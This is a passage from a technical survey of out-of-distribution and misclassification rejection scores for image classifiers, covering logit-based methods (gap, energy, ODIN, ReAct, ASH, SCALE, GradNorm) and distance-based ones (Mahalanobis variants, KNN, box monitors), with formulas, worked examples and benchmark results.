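The sum runs over the $M$ largest probabilities. With $\gamma = 0.1$, a class with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.87 to the score, and a class with a probability of 0.001 adds 0.50. In ordinary entropy, the first would count 50 times as much as the second. The idea is that a network gives a familiar image almost no probability outside the top class, so even small probabilities on other classes are a warning sign. The cutoff $M$ keeps hundreds of negligible classes from dominating the sum.

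### The gap between the top two logits

Rescaling all logits can change the order in which MSP ranks images, as the earlier example of temperature scaling showed, and the same is true of entropy and DOCTOR. The MSP formula shows why, since multiplying all logits by $\lambda$ turns each term into $e^{-\lambda(z_{(1)}-z_{(j)})}$. If $\lambda$ is large, the terms are negligible except for classes whose logits are close to the largest, and if it is small, every class counts about equally. Liang, Peng and Sun point out that no multiplier is the natural one, so a researcher could make a softmax score look better or worse just by rescaling the logits.

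They proposed using the gap between the two largest logits instead:

$$s_{\text{gap}} = -(z_{(1)} - z_{(2)})$$

Rescaling the logits multiplies every gap by the same factor, so their order doesn't change. Liang, Peng and Sun also proved that the orders given by MSP, entropy and DOCTOR all approach the order given by the gap as $\lambda$ grows. LeCun and colleagues used such a gap in 1989 to reject doubtful characters in a handwriting reader. A second version, the *geometric margin*, first divides each logit by the length of its class's weight vector, which turns the logit into a distance from a boundary in feature space.

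Liang, Peng and Sun showed how the rankings differ using four classes, one in each quadrant of a plane, with the axes as the boundaries between them. The point (1.5, 0.1) is 0.1 from the nearest boundary, and the point (0.3, 0.3) is 0.3 from it. Their classifier's logits give the first point a top probability of 48% and the second 37%, so MSP rejects the second point first. The gap is 0.14 for the first point and 0.42 for the second, so the gap score starts by rejecting the point closer to a boundary, where a smaller shift would change the label. The gap score kept its advantage when they moved the test points slightly at random. It lost this advantage at high coverage when the shifts were large enough to mix the classes thoroughly, but by then the classifier was nearly useless.

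They also tested the scores on EVA, a large network that labels 88.8% of test images correctly on *ImageNet*, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The test mixed ImageNet images with photographs from new classes. Accepting fewer predictions should lower the error rate among those accepted, and with the two gap scores it did. With MSP, entropy, maximum logit and energy, the error rate rose sharply as coverage approached zero, almost to its level when every prediction is accepted. Many of the predictions these scores ranked as safest were wrong. The result covers only one network, but the failure is serious for anyone who plans to accept only the most confident predictions.

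### Keeping the size of the logits

Softmax and the gap both discard the overall level of the logits. *Maximum logit* keeps it by using the largest logit directly:

$$s_{\text{max}} = -z_{(1)}$$

The *energy* score, which Liu and colleagues proposed for OOD detection in 2020, combines all the logits:

$$s_{\text{energy}} = -\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

The quantity after the minus sign is called the *log-sum-exp*. Consider two images with logits (5, 0, 0) and (10, 5, 5).

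| Rejection score | Logits (5, 0, 0) | Logits (10, 5, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| MSP: one minus the top probability | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| Entropy | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| Gap between the top two logits | −5 | −5 |
| Maximum logit | −5 | −10 |
| Energy | −5.01 | −10.01 |

The second vector is the first with 5 added to every logit. The top probability is about 0.987 in both cases, so the two images get the same MSP score, but the second scores as much safer on energy and maximum logit.

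The level of the logits is useful if networks give higher logits to images like those they were trained on. In the earlier cat-or-dog example, logits of (6, 2) and (−6, −10) gave "cat" the same probability. Their energy scores are −6.02 and 5.98, so if the first pair came from a cat and the second from a frog, a threshold at zero would separate them. Ordinary training does not directly enforce this pattern, because the usual loss depends only on the probability of the correct class, which does not change when the same number is added to all of an image's logits. If familiar images get higher logits overall, that is a by-product of how the network learned its features.

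Energy also loses information about ambiguity. The log-sum-exp can be written as

$$\log \sum_k e^{z_k} = z_{(1)} + \log\frac{1}{\max_k p_k}$$

For a fixed top logit, the sum is larger when the top probability is smaller. Logits of (10, 0, 0) give an energy score of −10.00, and logits of (10, 10, 0) give −10.69. Energy therefore ranks a tie between two classes as slightly safer than a clear winner. This can be reasonable for spotting new classes, since a photograph that strongly resembles two breeds of dog probably shows a dog, but it is a defect for spotting wrong labels, because one of the two breeds has to be wrong.

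The last term in the equation lies between zero and $\log K$, which is 2.3 for ten classes and 6.9 for a thousand. Energy and maximum logit therefore tend to rank images similarly.

The level of the logits helps more on some tests than on others. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement*, tested DenseNet-101, a convolutional network, and averaged the results over six OOD datasets. Replacing MSP with energy cut FPR@95 from 48.7% to 26.6% with CIFAR-10 as the known data, and from 80.1% to 68.5% with CIFAR-100. A broader comparison by Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, separates near-OOD from far-OOD images. On ImageNet, energy raised AUROC from 0.852 to 0.895 for far-OOD images, but for near-OOD images energy scored 0.759 and MSP 0.760. This fits the explanation above, since an image that shares many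 features with the known classes should also produce high logits.

### ODIN

*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) improved on MSP with *ODIN* ("out-of-distribution detector for neural networks"), which uses a high softmax temperature and makes a small adjustment to the image.

1. Run the network on the image $x$ and divide all logits by a temperature $T$ before applying softmax. Call the largest resulting probability $S(x; T)$.
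2. Work out how a change in each pixel would affect $\log S(x; T)$. Then shift every pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises it:
$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log S(x; T)\big)$$
3. Run the network on the adjusted image $\tilde{x}$ with the same temperature. The rejection score is $1 - S(\tilde{x}; T)$.

The label still comes from the original image, so ODIN does not affect accuracy. It requires a second run of the network and a gradient calculation for every image.

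The temperature was often as high as 1,000. At such a value all the probabilities are close to $1/K$, but small differences between images remain:

$$S(x; T) \approx \frac{1}{K}\left(1 + \frac{z_{(1)} - \bar{z}}{T}\right)$$

where $\bar{z}$ is the average logit. A very high temperature therefore ranks images by how far the top logit stands above the average of all classes, while a very low one ranks them by its lead over the runner-up. The high temperature brings the score closer to the raw logits, but it does not restore their overall level. The vectors (5, 0, 0) and (10, 5, 5) still tie, because each has a top logit 3.33 above its average.

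The second step borrows from adversarial attacks, which shift pixels to *lower* the probability of the true class. ODIN shifts them to raise the probability of the predicted class, so it does not need the true label. For a small $\varepsilon$,

$$\log S(\tilde{x}; T) \approx \log S(x; T) + \varepsilon \sum_i \left|\frac{\partial \log S(x; T)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

where the sum runs over the pixel values. The step thus adds a bonus for images whose top probability is sensitive to small changes. It helps only if in-distribution images get a larger bonus than OOD images, and Liang, Li and Srikant observed that they tend to.

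In the original experiments, on a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 with cropped Tiny ImageNet photographs as OOD data, FPR@95 fell from 34.7% with MSP to 4.3% with ODIN. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 67.8% to 17.3% with cropped photographs and from 82.2% to 44.3% with shrunken ones. The improvement was smaller on a Wide ResNet, where FPR@95 fell from 38.9% to 23.4% for CIFAR-10 with cropped photographs.

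These numbers depend on how Liang, Li and Srikant chose $T$ and $\varepsilon$. For each OOD dataset, they tried ten temperatures and 21 values of $\varepsilon$ on 1,000 of its images, kept the combination with the lowest FPR@95, and tested on the remaining images. Each detector was therefore tuned on the same kind of OOD image it was tested on, which is impossible when that kind isn't known in advance. The researchers argued that the choice of tuning images made little difference. Others had reservations, and *Generalized ODIN* (2020) changed the search for $\varepsilon$ so that it needs only in-distribution images.

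Zhang and colleagues tuned every method on a separate set of OOD images, whose classes did not appear in the test. ODIN did worse than MSP on CIFAR-10. Its AUROC was 0.829 against MSP's 0.880 for near-OOD images, and 0.880 against 0.907 for far-OOD images. They also used a different network and different OOD datasets, so the tuning may not explain the whole reversal. On ImageNet, ODIN beat MSP for far-OOD images but not for near-OOD ones, much like energy.

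### Changing the features or weights

The next four methods alter the calculation just before the logits. Let $a_1, \dots, a_D$ be the features of an image, also called *activations*. The logit of class $k$ is

$$z_k = \sum_{j=1}^{D} w_{kj}\,a_j + b_k$$

where the weights $w_{kj}$ and the constants $b_k$ come from training. In many convolutional networks the features have just passed through a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, so none of them is negative. Each method changes the features or the weights, recalculates the logits and usually applies the energy score to them.

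**ReAct**, by Sun, Guo and Li (2021), clips large activations. Every activation above a fixed limit $c$ is lowered to $c$:

$$a_j' = \min(a_j, c)$$

OOD images sometimes trigger a few extremely large activations, which can produce a high logit on their own. Known images usually reach a high logit through many moderate activations, so clipping should lower their logits less.

**DICE** (Sun and Li, 2022) removes weights from the last layer without changing the features. Developers calculate each weight's average contribution, $w_{kj}\,a_j$, over training images, then keep the weights with the largest averages and set the rest to zero. The same reduced layer processes every new image. The removed weights contribute little to recognizing known classes, but an unfamiliar image can activate the features they multiply, which would add noise to the logits if the weights were kept.

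**ASH**, by Djurisic and colleagues (2023), sets an image's smaller activations to zero and enlarges the rest. Let $Q$ be the sum of all activations and $Q_p$ the sum of those above the $p$-th percentile for that image. In the version that Xu and colleagues analysed, every activation up to the percentile becomes zero and every other one is multiplied by $e^r$, where

$$r = \frac{Q}{Q_p}$$

The ratio is at least 1 and is larger when the remaining activations make up a smaller part of the total. Djurisic and colleagues showed that this worked well but could not explain why, and invited others to do so.

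**SCALE** is Xu and colleagues' answer. It calculates the same ratio $r$ but removes nothing. All activations, large and small, are multiplied by $e^r$.

An invented example with four activations shows how the methods differ. The familiar image has fairly even activations, (3, 3, 2, 2), and the unfamiliar image has one dominant activation, (7, 2, 1, 0). All weights for the predicted class are 1, so both images start with a logit of 10. ReAct clips at 4, and the other methods split the activations at the median.

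| Method | Familiar image | Unfamiliar image |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 10 | 10 |
| ReAct | 10 | 7 |
| Pruning only | 6 | 9 |
| ASH: pruning and rescaling | 31.8 | 27.3 |
| SCALE: rescaling only | 52.9 | 30.4 |

Pruning alone reverses the order we want, because it removes 4 of the familiar image's 10 units of activation but only 1 of the unfamiliar image's 10. This also gives the familiar image a larger ratio of activation before pruning to activation after, 10/6 against 10/9, so rescaling favours it. In ASH, the rescaling has to offset the pruning's effect on the order.

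### Why pruning hurts and scaling helps

Xu and colleagues derived this pattern from two assumptions. The first is that, before the ReLU, an image's activations follow a bell curve with some mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The second is that the ratio $\mu/\sigma$ is higher for known images than for OOD images. When the ratio is low, the ReLU turns many activations into zero and a few large ones make up most of the total. Xu and colleagues proved that, for a range of percentiles, the top activations then hold a larger share of the total in OOD images than in known ones:

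$$\frac{Q_p^{\text{ID}}}{Q^{\text{ID}}} < \frac{Q_p^{\text{OOD}}}{Q^{\text{OOD}}}$$

Pruning removes a share $1 - Q_p/Q$ of an image's activation. This share is larger for known images, so pruning moves their energy scores toward those of OOD images. The scaling ratio, $Q/Q_p$, is also larger for known images, so scaling increases their activations more.

The evidence for the first assumption is modest. Xu and colleagues tested for departures from the bell curve and obtained average p-values between 0.08 and 0.30 across six datasets. Values above 0.05 mean the test found no clear departure, but they do not confirm the shape.

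The experiments are more convincing. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, a convolutional network, pruning alone lowered AUROC steadily as the percentile rose. Scaling alone raised AUROC until about the 85th percentile, and ASH scored between the two. Beyond that percentile, scaling also did worse, probably because too few of the 2,048 activations remained above the cutoff to give a reliable ratio. At the 85th percentile, SCALE reached an AUROC of 0.814 for near-OOD images, against 0.796 for ASH and 0.774 for ReAct. For far-OOD images, SCALE and ASH were practically equal at 0.965, so removing the pruning step helped mainly with near-OOD images, which are harder to detect.

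Another practical advantage of SCALE is that it keeps the predicted class the same, because multiplying all features by one number also multiplies every logit by that number, apart from the constants $b_k$. ReAct and ASH can change the predicted class, and in Xu and colleagues' tests they lowered ImageNet accuracy from 76.2% to 75.6% and 75.5%, respectively. Developers can avoid this loss by taking the label from the original features and using the edited ones only for the rejection score, which requires running the small last layer twice.

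### GradNorm

*GradNorm*, which Huang, Geng and Li proposed in 2021, uses gradients instead of logits. It measures how strongly the KL divergence between a uniform distribution and the softmax output would change if the network's weights changed. For the weights of the last layer, adding up the absolute gradients gives a simple formula:

$$s_{\text{GradNorm}} = -\Big(\sum_j |a_j|\Big)\Big(\sum_k \big|p_k - \tfrac{1}{K}\big|\Big)$$

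The first factor is the total size of the features and the second is the distance of the probabilities from uniform. An image looks safe if both are large. The formula shows that GradNorm is partly a feature score, and that it requires no gradient calculation if it uses only the last layer.

### Results on convolutional networks

Zhang and colleagues compared most of these methods using the same networks and test images. The table gives AUROC for near-OOD and far-OOD images. The CIFAR-10 network is a ResNet-18, and the ImageNet network is a ResNet-50.

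| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Maximum logit | 0.875 | 0.911 | 0.765 | 0.896 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.759 | 0.895 |
| ODIN | 0.829 | 0.880 | 0.748 | 0.895 |
| ReAct | 0.871 | 0.904 | 0.774 | 0.937 |
| DICE | 0.783 | 0.842 | 0.731 | 0.910 |
| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.957 |
| GradNorm | 0.549 | 0.576 | 0.730 | 0.903 |

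ASH is the best of these methods on ImageNet but the second worst on CIFAR-10, where GradNorm is barely better than chance. The number of classes or the size of the images cannot fully explain this, because DICE and ASH did well on CIFAR-10 in other experiments. On the DenseNet that Xu and colleagues used, energy had an FPR@95 of 26.6%, which DICE lowered to 20.8%, ASH to 15.1% and SCALE to 12.6%, while ReAct barely changed it, at 26.5%. These methods depend on how a network distributes its activations, which can differ between two networks trained on the same images.

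MSP, maximum logit, energy and GEN vary much less. *WeiPer* (Granz, Heurich and Landgraf, 2024) reports results for GEN on the same networks. On CIFAR-10, GEN's AUROC was 0.882 for near-OOD images and 0.914 for far-OOD images. On ImageNet, it was 0.769 and 0.898. GEN was at least slightly better than MSP in all four cases.

### Results on transformers

Many newer image classifiers are *transformers*, which divide a picture into patches and repeatedly exchange information between them. Their features usually come from a LayerNorm layer instead of a ReLU. LayerNorm shifts and rescales each vector to have an average of zero and a standard spread, then applies learned adjustments. The resulting values are both negative and positive, and few are exactly zero.

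*CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) tested seven of the methods in this section on ImageNet with one convolutional network, ResNet-50, and two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-B. The table gives average AUROC over eight OOD datasets.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.788 | 0.799 | 0.850 |
| Maximum logit | 0.822 | 0.804 | 0.852 |
| Energy | 0.820 | 0.793 | 0.840 |
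| ReAct | 0.862 | 0.818 | 0.867 |
| ASH | 0.837 | 0.368 | 0.534 |
| SCALE | 0.867 | 0.710 | 0.850 |
| GradNorm | 0.817 | 0.518 | 0.393 |

ASH fails badly, with an AUROC of 0.368 on ViT-B/16, which means that OOD images usually got *lower* rejection scores than known ones. Yang, Kim and Bahk explain that ASH relies on sparse activations, with many near zero and a few large, while transformer features are spread much more evenly. The formula may be another reason. If positive and negative activations largely cancel out, $Q$ can be close to zero or negative, and $Q/Q_p$ no longer measures what it did after a ReLU. Pruning also removes the most negative activations first, although these may carry as much information as the most positive ones. SCALE uses the same ratio but keeps all the activations, which may be why it fails less badly. It still does worse than MSP on ViT-B/16 and only matches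 it on Swin-B.

ReAct has the highest AUROC on both transformers in this table, but it did less well when Granz and colleagues tested ViT-B/16 with a different set of trained weights. Its AUROC for near-OOD images was 0.693, compared with 0.735 for MSP. For far-OOD images the two were almost equal, at 0.857 and 0.860. ASH again performed at about chance level, with 0.532 for near-OOD images and 0.516 for far-OOD images. GEN did best of the four, with 0.763 and 0.914.

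There is less evidence on transformers for the remaining methods. Yang, Kim and Bahk did not test ODIN, DICE, DOCTOR, GEN or the gap between the top two logits. The earlier experiment on EVA, which is a transformer, did include the gap, and the gap avoided the failure at low coverage that affected MSP and energy. However, that experiment measured errors among accepted predictions, so its results cannot be compared directly with the AUROC values above.

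## Scores based on distance to the training data

The scores in the previous section depend on the logits, but two very different feature vectors can produce the same logits. Distance-based scores compare the features themselves. A developer runs the training images through the trained network and stores their features, or a summary of them. The monitor then measures how far a new image's features are from the stored ones and may refuse the prediction if the distance is large. These scores are also post-hoc, but they require access to training images.

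Researchers designed them mainly to detect new classes, so "unsafe" means OOD in the experiments below.

### The Mahalanobis score

The obvious measure is the straight-line distance from an image's features to the average features of each class. It treats all directions alike, although features vary widely in some directions and hardly at all in others.

Suppose a class has two features with mean (0, 0) and covariance matrix diag(4, 0.25). The variances are 4 and 0.25, so the standard deviations are 2 and 0.5. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both 2 units from the mean. But (2, 0) is one standard deviation away, which is ordinary, while (0, 2) is four standard deviations away, which members of the class should almost never reach. The squared *Mahalanobis distance* divides each squared deviation by the variance in that direction:

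$$\frac{2^2}{4} + \frac{0^2}{0.25} = 1, \qquad \frac{0^2}{4} + \frac{2^2}{0.25} = 16$$

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, turned this distance into a rejection score. Write $\phi$ for an image's whole feature vector. For $N$ training images with features $\phi_i$ and labels $y_i$, of which $N_c$ belong to class $c$, the developer calculates a mean for each class and one covariance matrix for all classes:

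$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}\phi_i, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c \sum_{i:\,y_i=c}(\phi_i-\mu_c)(\phi_i-\mu_c)^\top$$

The score is the squared distance to the nearest class mean:

$$d_c(\phi) = (\phi-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\phi-\mu_c), \qquad s_{\text{Maha}} = \min_c d_c(\phi)$$

Sharing one covariance matrix across all classes allows the matrix to be estimated. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, which is too few to produce an invertible covariance matrix of 512 features for each class.

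The formula follows from assuming that the features of each class have a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu_c$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The log-probability density of $\phi$ under class $c$ is then $-\tfrac{1}{2}d_c(\phi)$ plus a constant, which is the same for every class. A high score therefore means that the features are improbable under every known class.

Lee and colleagues justified the assumption by linking it to softmax. If class $c$ makes up a share $\pi_c$ of all images, Bayes' rule makes its probability proportional to $\pi_c e^{-d_c(\phi)/2}$. Expanding the distance gives

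$$d_c(\phi) = \phi^\top\Sigma^{-1}\phi - 2\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\phi + \mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$$

The term $\phi^\top\Sigma^{-1}\phi$ is the same for every class, so it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to one. This leaves a softmax over logits with weights $\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$ and constants $-\tfrac{1}{2}\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c + \log\pi_c$. Gaussian features with a shared covariance thus lead to exactly the kind of final layer that classifiers have, but a network can have such a layer without having Gaussian features. A distance score keeps the cancelled term, which grows as the features move far out in any direction. Because softmax drops this term, a network can give an image a probability near 100% however remote its features are.

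Lee and colleagues added two refinements. One shifts each pixel slightly to bring the features closer to the nearest class mean, much as ODIN shifts pixels to raise the top probability. The other calculates a distance at each of several layers and sums the distances using learned weights. The table shows results for a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, with photographs of house numbers as OOD images.

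| Score | FPR@95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 67.5% | 0.899 |
| ODIN | 13.5% | 0.967 |
| Mahalanobis, last features only | 45.5% | 0.939 |
| With pixel shifts | 7.7% | 0.983 |
| With several layers | 8.6% | 0.984 |
| With both | 3.6% | 0.991 |

The basic distance beat MSP but not ODIN, so most of the improvement came from the refinements. Later researchers mostly dropped them and used only the features just before the logits, and the variants below do the same.

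### Subtracting what all classes share

House numbers look nothing like the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10. With near-OOD images, the Mahalanobis score does much worse. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, looked for the cause by splitting the distance into separate directions. If $\lambda_j$ is the variance along the $j$-th principal direction of $\Sigma$, and $l_j$ is how far the image lies from the class mean in that direction, then

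$$d_c(\phi) = \sum_{j=1}^{D}\frac{l_j^2}{\lambda_j}$$

One experiment tested a network trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 images as OOD. In the 120 directions with the largest variance, the OOD images were clearly farther from the training data than the CIFAR-100 images were. In the remaining directions, the two groups were about equally far away on average. Those directions still contributed a large part of the summed distance, and their random variation obscured the difference in the first 120.

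The *relative Mahalanobis score* subtracts a distance that ignores the classes. The developer fits one more Gaussian to all training features together, with mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$, and calculates the distance $d_0$ to it:

$$s_{\text{rel}} = \min_c d_c(\phi) - d_0(\phi)$$

In directions where the classes do not differ, the two Gaussians are nearly the same, so their contributions cancel.

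In an invented example, two equally common classes have means (−3, 0) and (3, 0), and each class has a variance of 1 in both directions. The combined data have a mean of (0, 0) and a variance of 10 in the first direction and 1 in the second.

| Features | Mahalanobis | Class-free distance | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0), at a class mean | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| (0, 0), halfway between classes | 9 | 0 | 9 |
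| (3, 3), unusual in the shared direction | 9 | 9.9 | −0.9 |

The relative score singles out the point between the classes. However, (3, 3) scores as no more suspicious than a perfectly typical member of the class, so the relative score is a poor choice if OOD images are likely to be unusual in the directions that the known classes share.

In the CIFAR-100 experiment, replacing the plain distance with the relative one raised AUROC from 0.749 to 0.810, slightly above the 0.801 of MSP. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, AUROC rose from 0.885 to 0.897. The benefit disappeared for a transformer pretrained on a much larger image collection and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, where the plain distance scored 0.944 and the relative one 0.931. Ren and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning removes most of the features that do not distinguish classes, which would leave little to subtract.

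### Scaling features to unit length

The Mahalanobis score also does well on some networks and badly on others of similar accuracy. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) compared two transformers trained for ImageNet. On NINCO, a set of new-class images checked to contain no ImageNet objects, the score's FPR@95 was 31.3% with a ViT-B/16 and 58.2% with a SwinV2-B, the more accurate classifier.

They traced the difference to the length of the feature vector, $\|\phi\|$. If features with hundreds of dimensions were Gaussian, the lengths within a class would all be close to $\sqrt{\text{tr}(\Sigma) + \|\mu_c\|^2}$, where $\text{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the sum of the variances. This roughly held for the ViT, but the SwinV2's lengths varied far more, both within and between classes. Images with short feature vectors got low Mahalanobis scores whether they were known or not, so the monitor accepted many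 OOD images. Plain black or single-colour pictures tend to produce short feature vectors, which explains why the score sometimes misses images that look easy to reject.

*Mahalanobis++* divides every feature vector by its length before doing anything else:

$$\hat\phi = \frac{\phi}{\|\phi\|}$$

The developer estimates the means and covariance from the rescaled training features, and the monitor rescales each new image's features in the same way. Rescaling brought the features closer to a Gaussian distribution and made the variances of different classes more similar. The average mismatch between class variances and the shared variance fell from 0.26 to 0.12 on the SwinV2 but stayed at 0.05 on the ViT, where it was already small.

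Müller and Hein tested 44 ImageNet networks on five OOD datasets. The table gives average FPR@95 for six of the networks and for all 44. "Contrastive" means that training pulled together the features of images from the same class.

| Network | MSP | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | Relative | Relative++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXtV2-B (convolutional) | 36.5% | 25.0% | 21.0% | 25.9% | 24.4% |
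| SwinV2-B (transformer) | 43.4% | 41.6% | 26.7% | 36.9% | 30.6% |
| DeiT3-B/16 (transformer) | 55.9% | 39.8% | 32.5% | 37.9% | 32.7% |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 46.5% | 25.7% | 28.3% | 30.8% | 31.5% |
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 72.0% | 49.5% | 52.0% | 62.5% | 70.4% |
| ResNet-50, contrastive | 54.0% | 95.5% | 44.5% | 90.2% | 63.7% |
| Average of all 44 | 52.7% | 42.5% | 34.9% | 41.8% | 38.9% |

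Rescaling lowered the plain score's FPR@95 on 41 of the 44 networks. The exceptions were the ordinary ResNet-50 and two ViTs that shared a training recipe, where FPR@95 rose by less than 3 percentage points. The improvement was largest where the plain score had failed. On NINCO, rescaling lowered the SwinV2's FPR@95 from 58.2% to 31.3%, the same as the ViT's FPR@95 without rescaling. In a separate test on the SwinV2 with 17 types of artificial image, such as noise, the plain score accepted more than 10% of the images for ten types, and Mahalanobis++ did so for none.

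Mahalanobis++ was also the best of the tested methods on 30 networks. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues found in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) that Mahalanobis++ or its relative version led on six of eight networks on a harder benchmark, though by small margins.

### How much the distances vary

The Mahalanobis score keeps the distance to the nearest class and throws the others away. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, found that these contain information too. A known image is usually close to one class mean and far from all the rest, while the distances of an OOD image are more even. Their score rewards variation:

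$$s_{\text{MahaVar}} = \min_c d_c(\hat\phi) - \alpha\,\text{Var}_c\big[d_c(\hat\phi)\big]$$

Suppose one image has squared distances of 10, 50, 50 and 50 to four classes, and another has 10, 30, 30 and 30. Mahalanobis++ gives both a score of 10. The variances of the squared distances are 300 and 75, so with $\alpha = 0.05$ the MahaVar scores are −5 and 6.25, which makes the second image look more suspicious.

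Kim and Yoon explain the pattern by *neural collapse*. Late in training, the features of each class tend to gather tightly around their mean, and the class means spread out until they are all equally far apart. If the collapse were complete, with $K$ classes and a distance $R$ between any two means, a known image would have one squared distance of zero and $K-1$ of $R^2$, giving a variance of $(K-1)R^4/K^2$. Kim and Yoon proved that OOD images have a lower variance as long as their features do not point too closely toward or away from any class mean.

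An equally spaced arrangement of $K$ points needs at least $K-1$ dimensions, so ImageNet's 1,000 classes need at least 999. A ResNet-50 has enough, with 2,048 features, but a ViT-B has only 768. The gains over Mahalanobis++ fit this explanation. AUROC rose by about 0.012 on the ResNet-50 and on a Swin-B, which has about as many features as classes, but by only 0.003 on the ViT-B.

Averaged over the three networks, AUROC rose from 0.878 to 0.886, and FPR@95 fell from 47.4% to 44.7%. Variance is useful only as a supplement, since its AUROC by itself was 0.599. On validation images, raising the constant $\alpha$ from its best value of 0.05 to 0.2 lowered the ResNet-50's AUROC from 0.928 to 0.893. The best $\alpha$ depends on the scale of the features. Lee and Kang (2026) avoid this problem in *Dataset identity, not novelty* by using a ratio called VarRatio.

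### Distance to the nearest training images

A mean and a covariance matrix describe an ellipsoid. If the features of a class form a crescent or two separate clumps, the ellipsoid also covers empty space, and an OOD image that lands there looks familiar. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested the features of each class for normality and found that they were not Gaussian. They proposed a score, *KNN*, that makes no assumption about shape:

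1. Run every training image through the network, divide its features by their length and store the result.
2. Do the same with the new image to get $\hat\phi$.
3. Calculate the straight-line distance from $\hat\phi$ to every stored vector.
4. Sort the distances and use the $k$-th smallest as the rejection score.

With $k = 1$, a single odd training image could make a strange input look familiar, whereas a larger $k$ requires several similar images. Sun and colleagues used validation data to choose $k$ from values between 1 and 5,000, settling on 50 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100. All vectors have length one, so the squared distance between two of them is 2 minus twice the cosine of the angle between them. The method therefore ranks training images by angle.

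On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, KNN had an average FPR@95 of 29.2% over five OOD datasets, against 37.9% for Mahalanobis and 57.7% for MSP. FPR@95 varied widely between the datasets.

| OOD dataset | Mahalanobis | KNN |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 9.2% | 28.0% |
| LSUN (scenes, cropped) | 67.7% | 18.5% |
| iSUN (scenes) | 6.0% | 24.7% |
| Textures | 23.2% | 26.7% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 83.5% | 47.8% |

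Mahalanobis did better than KNN on three of the five datasets but failed badly on the other two. KNN's worst result was less bad, which matters when the kind of OOD image isn't known in advance.

Storing and searching the training features takes memory and time. For CIFAR-10, the monitor has to store 50,000 vectors of 512 numbers, or about 100 megabytes at four bytes per number. For ImageNet and a ResNet-50, it has to store 1.28 million vectors of 2,048 numbers, or about 10 gigabytes, whereas the class means and covariance matrix for the same network take up about 25 megabytes. A direct search also compares each new image with all 1.28 million stored ones, which takes about 2.6 billion multiplications. Sun and colleagues point out that approximate search software can search even billions of vectors in milliseconds. The stored features still take up memory, however, and developers have to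 update their index whenever the training data changes.

### Boxes around the training features

Engineers who verify software often replace a complicated set of values with a simple shape that contains it. *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) applies this idea to neural networks. Its monitor records the lowest and highest value that each feature took for each class during training. These ranges form a box, and the monitor rejects an image whose features fall outside it.

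To build the boxes, the developer collects the features of the training images that the network classified correctly. A clustering algorithm divides the images of each class into groups with similar features, and each group gets its own box, because one large box for the whole class would contain more empty space. For a new image, the monitor checks only the boxes of the predicted class and accepts the prediction if any of them contains the image's features.

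In an example from Henzinger and colleagues, the training images of one class have the features (0.02, 0.33), (0.04, 0.30), (0, 0.27), (0, 0.30) and (0, 0.39). The box around them runs from 0 to 0.04 in the first feature and from 0.27 to 0.39 in the second. If the network assigns a new image with features (0.02, 0.45) to this class, the monitor rejects it because 0.45 is outside the second range. It would accept an image at (0.04, 0.39), a corner of the box, even though no training image is near that corner.

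For each feature, a box requires storing only two numbers and checking it takes two comparisons. Shapes such as polyhedra can fit the data more closely, but *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) used boxes after a preliminary comparison, partly because they take little memory to store and little computation to build and check.

The monitor never rejects an image that the developer used to build it, but it can reject new images of known classes. If a box is built from 1,000 images, a new image from the same source has a chance of up to 2 in 1,001 of setting a new minimum or maximum in any given feature. With 512 features, an image has up to about one out-of-range feature on average, and one is enough for rejection. The developer can enlarge the boxes to avoid this. Because the original method gives only a yes or no, the amount of enlargement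 then serves as a threshold.

In *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) turned the boxes into a graded score. Their *exceedance count* is the number of features outside the box, using whichever box of the predicted class gives the lowest count. The image at (0.02, 0.45) scores 1 and one at (0.5, 0.45) would score 2. With a threshold of a few exceedances, a familiar image can have an occasional new extreme value without being rejected.

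Yahiaoui and colleagues also extended the boxes to earlier layers. A convolutional layer applies the same filters at every position in the picture, so recording each position separately would make the boxes sensitive to where an object is. For each filter, they therefore record only the share of positions where it is active, its lowest response and its highest response. They cluster on the activity shares alone, because clustering works poorly with very many variables, and then draw the boxes with all three measures.

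### Distance to the decision boundary

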